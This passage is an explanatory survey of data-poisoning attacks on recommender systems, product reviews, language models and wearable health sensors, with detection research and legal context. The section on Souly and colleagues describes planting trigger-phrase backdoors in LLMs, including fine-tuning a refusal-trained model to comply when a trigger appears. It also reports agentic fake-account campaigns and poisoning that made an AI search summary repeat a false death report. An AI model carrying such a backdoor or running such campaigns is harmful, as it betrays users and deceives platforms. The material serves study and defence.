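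Researchers have since adapted the approach to more realistic targets. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) focuses on the short list of suggestions that customers see and looks for the real users who most affect a target item's place in it. Wang and Du (2025), in *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles*, dealt with recommenders that use information besides ratings, which a convincing fake profile must also imitate. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, used a team of AI agents that coordinates fake accounts and slows down when the platform seems to be filtering them.

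### Ten fake accounts among 22,000 users

According to Mao and colleagues, most earlier attacks needed fake accounts equal to at least 1 per cent of a platform's users, or 10,000 accounts on a site with a million users. They designed their own attack, IndirectAD, to work with 0.1 per cent or less.

The attacker looks for a "trigger" item that the targeted users would accept more readily than the one he or she wants to promote. Fake accounts then interact with both items, so the recommender learns to associate them and starts suggesting the promoted item to people who like the trigger. To choose the trigger and fill in the rest of each fake profile, the attacker trains a substitute recommender on part of the platform's data, without knowing which algorithm the platform uses.

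Mao and colleagues measured how many of the targeted users had the promoted item in their top 20 suggestions. The results below are for a matrix-factorisation recommender, and the number of fake accounts was 0.1 per cent of the number of users in the attacker's part of the data.

| Data | Fake accounts | No attack | Earlier attack | IndirectAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 10 | 0% | 0% | 1.14% |
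| Amazon arts and crafts | 9 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.73% |
| Steam video games | 15 | 0% | 0.12% | 0.83% |
| MovieLens films | 3 | 5.36% | 5.57% | 6.51% |

The percentages for books are all multiples of 1/1,050, which suggests that the attacker targeted only about 1,050 people and reached about 12 of them. With five fake accounts instead of ten, the share reached fell to 0.38 per cent, or about four people. On MovieLens, a single fake account seemed to raise the share from 5.82 to 6.20 per cent, but two recommenders trained without any attack differed by more than that.

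IndirectAD's advantage over the earlier attack also varies between tests. In a later experiment on the book data, with randomly chosen target users, IndirectAD reached 0.74 per cent and the earlier attack reached 0.31 per cent instead of zero. The results support the claim that very few accounts can have some effect, but they don't show that ten accounts could make a book popular.

### Finding the fake profiles

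Mao and colleagues tried to detect their own attack with an existing method, Catch the Black Sheep, which starts from suspicious actions and then treats connected users and items as more suspicious too. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random fake account as more suspicious than a random real one. The method scored at most 0.22, where guessing would score 0.5, so it usually ranked the real users as more suspicious. An operator who knew this could reverse the ranking and score at least 0.78.

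A simpler detector based on which items appear together in a profile scored 0.72. When only 30 per cent of the fake accounts contained both the trigger and the promoted item, its score fell to 0.61, close to its 0.60 against the earlier attack. But this also reduced the attack's reach from 0.74 to 0.40 per cent of the targeted users.

In *SemanticShield*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) detect fake accounts using information about the items themselves, which older detectors ignore. They first select accounts that closely resemble another account or concentrate on unpopular items. A language model then reads the titles and descriptions of everything such an account has interacted with, and assesses whether a real person would plausibly have chosen that mix. For this task, they trained a small model of 1.5 billion parameters on examples of real and fake accounts.

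For the test, the researchers added fake accounts equal to 1 per cent of the real users and averaged the results over six kinds of attack.

| Data | Black Sheep: fakes caught | Black Sheep: real users flagged | SemanticShield: fakes caught | SemanticShield: real users flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens films | 95.0% | 1.59% | 100% | 0.07% |
| News articles | 86.4% | 1.67% | 99.4% | 0.24% |
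| Amazon clothing | 76.9% | 1.77% | 99.7% | 0.51% |

A detector with a low false-alarm rate can still flag more real users than fake ones. MovieLens has 6,040 users in this test, so there were 60 fake accounts. Black Sheep would catch 57 of them and also flag about 96 real people, while SemanticShield would catch all 60 and flag about four. But if an attacker on the clothing site used as few accounts as in the smallest IndirectAD tests, 0.05 per cent, there would be about five fakes among 10,560 customers, and SemanticShield would flag about 54 real customers even if it caught all five. An operator could still leave all of these accounts out of training, since losing 54 customers' data would do little harm, but banning them would be much harder to justify.

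SemanticShield was trained on examples of all six attacks. It did almost as well on two attacks it had not been trained on, catching 97 to 100 per cent of the fakes. However, none of these attackers tried to fool the language model, and an attacker who knew about the model could use a language model to choose items that make sense together.

Ordinary quality checks would probably have missed the attacks. On MovieLens, the top 50 suggestions included a film the user had actually chosen for 34.7 per cent of users without an attack and 34.3 per cent with one.

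### Plays and clicks as ratings

Many recommenders learn from behaviour instead of star ratings. They treat a play, a click or a purchase as approval and record it as a 1 in the table, so a program that plays a song repeatedly is in effect rating it.

Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reported that the streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. These tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams, and up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* puts the fraudulent share of streams across the whole catalogue at 8 per cent. If both figures describe the same period, fraudulent plays of AI tracks made up at most 2.6 per cent of all streams, or about a third of the fraud, and most fake plays went to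 other music. The counts are Deezer's own, and the company sells its technology for detecting AI music.

Fraudsters usually do this to collect royalties, and any effect on recommendations is a by-product. That effect may still help them, because a recommended song attracts real listeners, whose plays then look like further evidence of demand. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Deezer broke this loop by removing AI songs from automated and editorial playlists, to find out how many people really chose them. About 70 per cent of the remaining streams were fraudulent at the time.

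Deezer still keeps AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations and pays no royalties on streams it identifies as manipulated, which removes the main motive for faking them. To protect a recommender, the operator also has to delete fake plays from its training data, including fake plays of songs by human musicians.

### What a platform can check about a review

A written review gives a platform more to examine than a bare rating. The platform can check sales records to see whether the account bought the product. It can also check the account's age and past reviews, which may reveal a group of accounts that keep reviewing the same sellers. It can look for sudden bursts of praise, though these may be honest. None of these checks shows whether the reviewer used the product and described the experience honestly.

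Some sellers pay for fake reviews that are tied to real purchases. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), by Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio, describes how sellers on Amazon recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. A recruit bought the product and posted a five-star review, and the seller refunded the purchase. Ratings and the number of reviews rose briefly. After sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, especially for new products, which suggests that many buyers found the products worse than the reviews had promised.

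A purchase check still makes manipulation more expensive. If a product costs £20, the five fake ratings in the earlier example require £100 in refunds, and the 500 for the better-known product require £10,000. The seller's net cost is lower, because the platform passes most of the purchase price back to the seller. The seller loses the platform's commission, the goods and any fee for the reviewer.

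A 2023 study by the UK's Department for Business and Trade estimated that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms is fake (cited in Meng, Harvey and colleagues, *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, 2025). Most of the fake reviews were positive. The estimate includes both reviews that people wrote for a reward and reviews written by machines.

### What the law requires

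Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission rule has banned businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews by people who do not exist or never used the product, and reviews that misrepresent the reviewer's experience, including when AI generates them. Businesses also may not pay for reviews on condition that they are positive, or that they are negative about a competitor. Knowing violations can lead to civil penalties. The rule does not require platforms that merely host their customers' reviews to check them.

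Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 requires businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fake ones. It also bans submitting or commissioning fake reviews, and reviews that hide a payment or other incentive. These provisions took effect in April 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover without going to court first.

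Both sets of rules depend on whether the review reflects a real experience, which a platform cannot observe. Neither forbids customers from using a language model to describe a real experience.

### Recognising machine-written reviews

Language models have made fake reviews very easy to write. Meng and colleagues tested whether people could tell real product reviews from machine-written ones, and they were right 50.8 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. Participants were too suspicious of positive reviews and particularly bad at judging fake negative ones, which would help a seller who wants to harm a competitor. Language models used as judges in the study did no better. They tended to accept reviews as real and relied on superficial features such as length.

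People do about as badly with other kinds of text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged personal profiles and were right 50 to 52 per cent of the time, and another study in which training raised accuracy only to about 55 per cent. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) found that 1,054 participants could not reliably recognise machine-written news articles, even those by fairly small models. However, participants who said they had expertise in the subject judged more accurately, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* reports that people who write with language models every day recognised machine-written non-fiction well. Experienced moderators might therefore help a platform more than reports from ordinary customers, though product reviews are short and offer fewer clues.

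Results for specialised detectors of machine-written text vary widely. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) compared several on 32,000 texts, a quarter of them Yelp reviews and the rest scientific papers, stories and news. People wrote half of the texts. The best detector overall had an AUC of 0.742, which means it would rank a random human text as more machine-like than a random machine text about a quarter of the time.

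Detectors have done much better on academic peer reviews, which are usually far longer than product reviews. In *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), a detector named MELD flagged 0.1 per cent of 110,080 human reviews from before 2023 and almost all reviews that a language model had written from scratch. It also flagged 39.5 per cent of the human reviews that a language model had polished without changing their points. On 415,248 reviews from 2023 onwards, whose origin is unknown, MELD flagged 37 per cent and a second detector, GigaCheck, flagged 14 per cent. A platform's estimate of how many of its reviews were machine-written could therefore vary widely with the detector it used.

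*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) found that all the detectors tested struggled with human reviews polished by a language model. The commercial detector Pangram flagged none of the purely human reviews. Fast-DetectGPT caught only 70 per cent of the fully machine-generated reviews and flagged 4.6 per cent of the polished ones. The researchers' own classifiers did not work on reviews by language models missing from the training data, so a fraudster might evade them by switching models.

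Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would not show whether a review is genuine. A customer with poor English may use a language model to describe a real problem with a kettle, while a paid reviewer may praise the same kettle in their own words without having used it. Removing every machine-written review would delete the customer's review and keep the paid one. For this reason, Meng and colleagues recommend that platforms rely on trustworthy proof of purchase. This stops mass-produced reviews from accounts that bought nothing, but it does not stop the refund scheme on Amazon.

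Companies also train classifiers on reviews to sort opinions into positive and negative, and attackers can poison these classifiers too. Developers of language models collect reviews as training text, along with other comments from the web.

### Tay and the comments it learned from

Tay, Microsoft's short-lived Twitter chatbot, is the best-known case of users corrupting a language system through their messages. Microsoft withdrew Tay after it posted racist and abusive messages, and blamed a coordinated attack by some users. Some of the worst posts came from a function that made Tay repeat whatever a user told it to, which requires no learning. Microsoft published no technical account of how Tay learned from conversations, so it is unclear how much of its behaviour came from poisoned training data.

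Developers of today's large language models usually collect a huge body of web text, including comments, train a model on it and release the model months later. An attacker has to leave text where the developer will find it and cannot see the result until the model is released. Each comment is also a tiny part of the training text. If training worked like an average rating, an attacker would have to write a fixed share of that text to have a given effect.

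### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the poisoned share of the training data matters. This is the study of 250 tampered documents that Anand reported. The researchers trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Following common practice, they gave larger models more text, about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

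Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. This was meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers tested for it by comparing the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had visibly degraded.

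A hundred documents were not enough, but with 250 or 500, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. Earlier research had assumed that attackers control a share of the training data such as 0.1 per cent, which for this model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

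The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data during fine-tuning, a later stage of training. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, and added poisoned examples in which it complied if a trigger was present. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

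This differs from the average rating, where 2,000 honest ratings nearly cancelled out five fake ones. A likely reason is that ordinary web pages never contain the attacker's trigger phrase, so they do little to counteract the attack, like the unrelated votes in the experiments of Hillel and colleagues. If so, the finding should not carry over to claims that many pages discuss. An attacker trying to make a model describe a famous phone as unreliable would have to compete with all the phone's genuine reviews.

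Souly and colleagues tested only narrow behaviours, such as producing gibberish or switching from English to German. They did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the safety training that commercial models receive afterwards. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters, and many commercial models are much larger. They put the poisoned documents directly into the training set, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters, and long runs of random tokens are easy to spot. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, far more than most comments.

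### The poisoning campaigns of 2026

Some people now openly try to poison language models as a protest. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing online movement in August 2026. One project, Poison Fountain, began in January. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it gives website owners links to faulty code, which they can hide in their pages for AI companies' web crawlers to follow. Its organisers call machine intelligence a threat to humanity and want to damage it. Nobody has shown that the project has affected a trained model, and developers may be able to filter out the code.

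AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports on a Reddit community that started in January and had 46,000 followers by August. Posts in a coordinated campaign claimed that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026 after his vice president bit him. For a time, the AI summary in DuckDuckGo's search engine repeated the false report of his death to users who asked whether he was dead. This was the campaigns' most visible success, and it did not require training a model on the posts.

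Such a summary draws on web pages that the search engine finds when a user asks a question. The false posts only had to appear among the results, and the operator could correct the answer by excluding them, without changing the model. If a model had learned the claim in training, it might repeat it even without search results, and removing it could require further training. Asking the same model with search switched off is a simple way to tell whether the claim came from search results or training, although a model may also invent a false answer.

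| | Live search answer | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| When false text takes effect | As soon as the search engine finds it | After the next round of training |
| Typical repair | Exclude the pages | Filter the data and train again |
| Evidence from the 2026 campaigns | A false answer in DuckDuckGo, since corrected | No demonstrated effect |

Companies have a commercial reason to use the same method. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that the poisoning groups are doing much the same thing as brands that try to influence what AI systems write about them. A hundred invented customer stories about a mattress could change a search summary in the same way as the rabies posts, and would be much harder to recognise as false.

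Reddit told AdNews that its improved detection had caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments and was blocking 23 million views of spam a day. It has taken no action against the poisoning community, which it considers obvious satire.

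## Health monitors and other distributed sensors

Operators rarely check a sensor reading against a second instrument, because sensors work unattended on wrists, in homes and on airfields and produce far more readings than anyone could check by hand. Each reading also passes through several devices, often owned by different people or companies, before it reaches a training record.

### From a heartbeat to a training record

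The record from the invented monitoring service contains a heart rate of 96 beats per minute. Wristbands usually measure heart rate by shining green light into the skin and measuring how much is reflected. Blood absorbs green light, so the reflection dips each time a heartbeat pushes more blood into the wrist.

The wristband's firmware, the software built into the device, finds these dips and measures the time between them. If they are 0.625 seconds apart, the heart rate is 60/0.625, or 96 beats per minute. Arm movements also cause dips, which the firmware tries to filter out using a motion sensor. The wristband then sends the result to the patient's phone. Other systems use a gateway, a box that collects readings from several sensors in a building.

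The phone adds the time and account name and uploads everything to the operator's cloud storage. A program there pairs the heart rate from shortly before an alert with the label, which is the patient's later answer about whether the alert was useful. Someone can tamper with the data at any of these steps.

| Step | What can change | Who could change it | Check that might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
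| Physical quantity | A heater warms the thermometer, or another person wears the wristband | Anyone who can reach the sensor | A second sensor in the same place |
| Sensing element | The detector is covered, loose or badly calibrated | Wearer, installer, manufacturer | Comparison with a reference instrument |
| Firmware | A hidden offset, or different filtering | Manufacturer, or a hacker who installs altered software | Comparison with the approved software, or a test with a known pulse |
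| Phone or gateway | Values, times, account names, missing uploads | The phone's owner, the app's developer, malicious software | A signature made on the wristband, and message numbers that reveal gaps |
| Cloud storage | Stored values, deleted readings | An employee or intruder with write access | Access logs, and copies of the original signed messages |
| Training record | Wrong units, wrong patient, wrong time, false label | Data engineers, or the patient in the case of the label | Rebuilding a sample of records from the raw readings |

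The last step can go wrong even if every value is genuine. Suppose the service raises an alert at 3.00 and looks up the average heart rate from 2.45 to 3.00. If the phone's clock is an hour fast, the readings labelled with those times were taken from 1.45 to 2.00, when the patient was still sleeping calmly. The record then pairs a calm heart rate with an alert that the patient found useful. An attacker who can change the clock can therefore corrupt the record without falsifying any readings. The service could detect this by comparing the phone's timestamps with the uploads' arrival times.

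### What encryption and signatures protect

Encryption stops an eavesdropper from reading a message. To show that a message came from a particular wristband and that nobody has altered it, the device can add a tag. In a simple version, the wristband and the service share a secret key k. For a reading m with message number c, the wristband calculates

t = F(k, m, c)

and sends m, c and t. The service repeats the calculation and accepts the reading only if it gets the same tag. Someone who changes 96 to 76 on the way cannot work out the new tag without the key. The message number exposes old readings that someone sends again, as well as gaps where readings have gone missing.

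The tag protects a reading only after the device calculates it, so an air sensor beside a radiator can send a false temperature with a valid tag. Altered firmware can also send false readings with valid tags if it has access to the key. Checking the installed software would catch a hacker's version, but not an altered version that the manufacturer had approved.

If the service checks the tag and then stores only the number 96, an employee can later change that number without creating a mismatch. Keeping the original message and its tag makes a later check possible. But if the wristband and the service share a key, anyone who can read the service's copy of the key can forge tags. Public-key signatures avoid this because the wristband signs with a private key and the service needs only the matching public key to check the signature. If only the phone signs its uploads, the phone's owner can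 still change the readings before the phone signs them.

### The Paris temperature sensor

The French weather service, Météo-France, suspects that someone tampered with a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris in April 2026. Polymarket, a website for betting on real events, used readings from that one weather station to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris.

In *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim reported for CNN that the temperature reading on 6 April was about 18 °C in the afternoon, jumped to 22 °C at around 7 p.m. and then fell back. They put one Polymarket user's winnings at $14,000, while Euronews (2026) reported almost €30,000.

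The second spike came on 15 April. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), the temperature peaked at 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and had fallen to 16.9 °C before rising to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that a trader who had staked $119 on a higher temperature made a profit of $21,398. That payout implies a market probability of about 1 in 180. The stake was 20 times the trader's usual bet, and the trader later deleted the account.

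A rise of 5 °C in 12 minutes on a cooling evening is suspicious in itself, but comparison with other stations gave stronger evidence. NPR reported that the analytics firm Bubblemaps found no other station in the area had recorded the spike. A mass of warm air would probably have reached some of them.

Humidity at the airport also fell abruptly, according to Ruben Hallali, the head of the weather firm HD Rain. This fits a heat source close to the instruments. Warm air can hold more water vapour, so heating air from 16.9 to 21.9 °C without removing moisture lowers a relative humidity of 60 per cent to about 44. Changing only the temperature figure in the computer system would not have caused such a drop. A real gust of warm air would have, though, so the humidity reading alone doesn't prove tampering.

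Météo-France told DL News that it based its complaint to the airport police on sensor data and physical findings on one of its instruments, but it did not describe the findings. People in online forums suggested that someone had used a hairdryer or a lighter. The French gambling regulator ANJ wrote in *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) that the sensors may have been hacked. Nobody has publicly confirmed any method.

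The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May, and no arrest or charge has been publicly reported. On 16 July, ANJ ordered internet providers to block Polymarket as an illegal gambling service. ANJ also criticised the site for not checking users' identities. Kar-Gupta (2026) reported in *France blocks access to Polymarket website* that the block will last until the site complies with French rules.

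Polymarket had already switched its Paris bets to a sensor at Le Bourget airport on 19 April, but they still depend on a single sensor. If Polymarket used the median of five stations, an attacker would have to tamper with at least three of them to control the result.

Gamblers have also tried to bribe the people who record the readings. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in the 1920s, people in St. Louis and other American cities offered weather officials up to $1,000 to falsify the hourly temperature record. Readings from neighbouring stations could have exposed a false entry too, as could the station's own instrument, which would still have shown the true temperature.

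The suspected aim in the Paris case was to win bets, and no machine-learning model is known to have been trained on the false readings, so it was not data poisoning. If someone had used the readings for training, the damage would have depended on which feature the model used. A model that learned from daily maxima would have received a badly wrong value, because the spike on 15 April raised the day's maximum from 18.8 to 21.9 °C. A model that learned from daily means would hardly have been affected. If the spike added an average of 3 °C for half an hour, it raised the day's mean by only 3 × 0.5/24, or about 0.06 °C.

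### Poisoning experiments on health data

The Paris spikes were noticed quickly because many people were watching a public sensor. Kennedy and colleagues report that members of Infoclimat, an association of weather enthusiasts, flagged both spikes. Hallali was watching because his firm certifies insurance policies that pay out automatically when the weather meets a stated condition. The public does not watch a patient's heart rate in this way, and there is no neighbouring station to check it against.

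No one has publicly documented the poisoning of a deployed health model through its sensors. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because operators have few ways to notice such an attack. Researchers have, however, shown that poisoning works on stored health data, as in the warfarin-dose experiment in *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018).

In an early demonstration, *Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Mozaffari Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues (2015) attacked six learning algorithms on five health-care datasets. Some attacks pushed the model towards one chosen wrong answer, and others caused errors in general. The researchers designed the attacks for both fixed datasets and ones that keep growing, like the monitoring service's.

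The attacker needed only summary statistics of the training data, not the patients' records. Some attacks worked without any access to the data, though less well. Keeping health records secret therefore gives the model only limited protection against poisoning.

As a defence, Mozaffari Kermani and colleagues proposed tracking several measures of accuracy and looking for unusual changes. This requires test data that the attacker has not touched, as Kaspersky's experiment with its email filter showed. An attack on a few patients may also be too small to show up in an overall score.

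Research on wearables has concentrated on activity recognition, which uses motion sensors to work out whether someone is walking, sitting or climbing stairs. A phone or watch measures acceleration in three directions many times a second. A program splits these measurements into short windows, and each window becomes a record labeled with an activity. The label often comes from the wearer or an observer's notes, so an attacker can falsify it without touching the sensor.

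Shahid, Imteaj and colleagues (2022), in *Label Flipping Data Poisoning Attack Against Wearable Human Activity Recognition System*, described what they believed to be the first attack of this kind. They defined the best possible attack, but it is impractical to compute. Even with 1,000 records and six activities, there are about 2.6 × 10³⁰ ways to mislabel ten records, and an exhaustive search would have to train a model for each. They therefore chose the false labels with a randomised method.

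Shahid and colleagues tested the attack on UCI HAR, a public smartphone dataset, with four kinds of classifier. The attacker did not know how the classifiers worked. To defend against the attack, they compared each record with its nearest neighbours, the records with the most similar sensor values, and used the neighbours' labels to find and correct false ones. They recommend this defence where an operator can already trust part of the data.

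An attacker can also make false labels harder to spot by swapping the labels of similar activities. A phone stays almost still whether its owner is sitting or standing, so an inspector might take a swapped label for an honest mistake. Labelling a jogger as sitting is much easier to notice. In the monitoring service, swapping walking and jogging could teach the model to underestimate how hard a patient is exercising, and so to misjudge whether a fast heartbeat is concerning.

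### Repairing labels with a language model

In *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems*, Mithsara, Yang and colleagues (November 2025) used language models to find and correct false activity labels in wearable sensor data. They gave the model raw sensor readings with an activity label, told it to act as an expert and reason step by step, and asked whether the label was false and, if so, what it should have been.

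The researchers used three public datasets. MotionSense contains recordings of 24 people with an iPhone in a front pocket, HHAR of nine people using twelve phones and watches, and WISDM of 36 people with Android phones. For each dataset, the researchers tried all 30 ways of mislabelling one of six activities as another. They gave the language models zero, one or three correctly labelled examples per activity.

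For comparison, the researchers trained a nearest-neighbour classifier and two neural networks, an LSTM and TinyBERT, on 40,915 labelled readings per activity. For the language models, the repair scores in the table are the share of detected false labels that they replaced with the right one. For the other methods, the scores are a comparable measure of how often they found the right activity.

| Method | MotionSense | HHAR | WISDM |
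|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 20% | 28% | 13% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 97% | 90% or 83% | 83% |
| GPT-4, three examples per activity | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nearest neighbours | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| LSTM | 83% | 74% | 80% |
| TinyBERT | 59% | 63% | 62% |

The study gives two different values for GPT-4 on HHAR. In the test with one example per activity, its summary gives GPT-4 and Gemini perfect repair scores on MotionSense, but the detailed results show that both changed a false "downstairs" label to "walking" when the person was going upstairs.

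GPT-4 with three examples per activity did as well as the nearest-neighbour method on two datasets and much better on the third. It needed 18 labelled examples, while the classifier needed hundreds of thousands of readings. Those 18 still have to be correct, so the method reduces the need for trusted data but doesn't remove it.

A more serious weakness is that Mithsara and colleagues tested only false labels, so a program that called every label false would have detected 100 per cent of them. GPT-3.5 may have done nearly that. Without examples, it flagged 90 per cent of the false labels on MotionSense but named the right activity for only 20 per cent of those. Random guessing among the other five activities would also be right 20 per cent of the time. GPT-4's high repair scores are better evidence that it could recognise the activities, but its false alarm rate is unknown.

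False alarms matter more here than for a detector that only flags records, because a wrong repair creates a new false label. The number of false labels left afterwards is

missed false labels + badly repaired ones + true labels wrongly changed.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 labels are false, and the language model corrects all of them. If it also changes 2 per cent of the 9,900 true labels, the data will contain 198 false labels, nearly twice as many as before.

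The method also assumes the sensor readings are accurate and checks only the label. If an attacker made a sitting patient's readings look like jogging, the language model might change the correct label "sitting" to "jogging", which would complete the attack. The experiments did not test falsified readings or an attacker who knew about the check.

Speed was another obstacle. A window of 100 readings from MotionSense lasts two seconds, so a device worn for 24 hours produces 43,200 windows. Given three examples per activity, GPT-4 took about 21 seconds per window, so processing one day's data would take ten and a half days if the queries ran one after another. Once trained, the nearest-neighbour classifier took about a hundredth of a second per test. Newer language models may be faster and more accurate than those in the study, and an operator could check just a sample of the windows.

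### Why ordinary changes look like manipulation

Heart-rate readings also change for many innocent reasons. A simple model of one reading is

y = h + d + a + e,

where h is the patient's true heart rate, d the device's usual error, a the attacker's change and e random noise. The service sees only y. If the reading falls by four beats, the patient's heart may have slowed, the device may have developed a fault, or someone may have manipulated it.

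More readings can show that a patient's heart rate has changed, but not whether the cause is tampering or a real change in the patient. Suppose the patient's daily average varies with a standard deviation of about five beats per minute. A fall of four beats on one day then means little. If the daily variations are independent, averaging over 25 days reduces the uncertainty to 5/√25, or one beat, and a four-beat fall becomes clear. But the patient could show the same fall after starting a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart.

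A second wristband on the other wrist would give z = h + d′ + e′. The difference between the two readings is

y − z = (d − d′) + a + (e − e′).

Comparing readings from two wristbands on the same person cancels out the true heart rate, so exercise and medication can't explain a difference between them. The comparison can't distinguish a device fault from an attack, though, and an attacker who controls both wristbands can avoid creating a difference by shifting both readings together. Engineers may be able to tell whether an error is deliberate by examining the firmware.

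Replacing a device can cause a much larger change. According to Mithsara and colleagues, the phones and watches in HHAR typically took between 50 and 200 readings a second and had different internal calibrations. A program that assumes 50 readings a second treats 100 readings as two seconds of walking. If a patient who takes two steps a second switches to a phone that takes 200 readings a second, those 100 readings cover only half a second and contain one step. The program would then calculate that the patient had slowed to one step every two seconds. Recording the device model and its settings with every reading prevents this mistake, as long as the device reports them accurately.

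Sensor drift, a gradual change in a sensor's error, is harder to recognise because it has no clear start. An air temperature sensor that gains 0.01 °C a day reads almost 4 °C too high after a year, but the change from one day to the next is too small to notice. If the operator regularly retrains the model on recent readings, it adapts to the drift. An attacker who changes readings equally slowly can benefit from the same adaptation, as with detectors of attacks on industrial plants. Regular calibration against a reference instrument would reveal both the drift and the manipulation.

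Missing readings can mislead a model even when the remaining ones are correct. Suppose a patient's heart rate averages 60 beats per minute during eight hours of sleep and 84 during the other sixteen, for a daily average of 76. If the patient charges the wristband overnight, the recorded average becomes 84. Someone who controls the phone that uploads the readings could produce the same result by blocking the night's uploads. If the wristband numbered its messages, gaps in the numbering would show that readings had disappeared on the way to the service, but not why a wristband had recorded nothing.

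An operator can often leave a faulty device's data out of training without knowing whether the fault was deliberate. If several hundred wristbands start reading four beats per minute too low after the same software update, the operator should correct their later readings or leave them out. But leaving out every patient whose heart rate suddenly rose would remove many who had fallen ill, and the model would have few examples of the patients it most needs to recognise.

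These distinctions are easier to make in other sensor networks. If many phones measure noise or air quality on the same street, an operator can compare their readings and estimate which contributors are reliable. A person usually has only one health monitor, so there is no second device to compare it with.

### How privacy rules limit inspection

Asking the patient or checking the clinic's records may be the easiest way to explain a strange heart rate, but privacy rules can make both difficult. European law gives health data special protection. It also requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose and to delete or anonymise the data once they no longer need them. American health privacy rules limit many uses of patient records to the minimum necessary, although they do not cover every company that sells wearables.

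Following these rules can remove information that security checks need, even though the rules do not forbid the checks. A data engineer who sees a code instead of a name cannot call the patient. If the service has deleted the original light measurements, nobody can recalculate the heart rate to check whether it was really 96. A hospital may hold an electrocardiogram from the same afternoon, but the service needs a legal basis to obtain it and a reliable way to match it to the right patient. Records of which device produced each reading can help investigators find a bad batch but can also help identify the wearer.

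Some health projects keep data private through federated learning. Each hospital or phone trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central operator, who combines them. The operator never sees the records, so cannot check them for false values. Mithsara and colleagues point out that a malicious participant can also send harmful changes directly.

Their own method has the opposite problem, because it sends raw sensor data to an outside company. They estimate the chance that someone intercepts at least one of m messages as

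1 − (1 − p)ᵐ,

where p is the chance for a single message. Even if p is one in a million, checking all 43,200 windows from one day gives a risk of about 4 per cent. The formula leaves out the language-model provider, which receives every message anyway. Mithsara and colleagues suggest running smaller models on the device or close to it. That would keep the data private, but the operator would then have to trust software on a device that an attacker may control.

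## Filtering suspicious records before training

An operator who can see the training records can try to remove the false ones before they affect the model. An outlier filter does this automatically by giving every record a suspicion score and discarding those too far from the rest. Such filters stop many simple attacks, but an attacker who knows how a filter works can often write false records that pass it.

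### Four ways to score a record

A filter can compare a record with the centre of its class (the records that share its label), with its nearest neighbours, or with a trained model's prediction. It can also measure how the record changes a model's accuracy. In the table, x is the record's feature vector and y is its label.

| Measure | Suspicion score |
|---|---|
| Distance from the class centre | ‖x − μ_y‖, where μ_y is the average feature vector of all records with label y |
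| Nearest neighbours | The distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour, or the share of its k nearest neighbours with a different label |
| Training loss | ℓ(θ; x, y), the error on this record of a model θ trained on all the data |
| Effect on accuracy | Test errors after training with the record, minus test errors after training without it |

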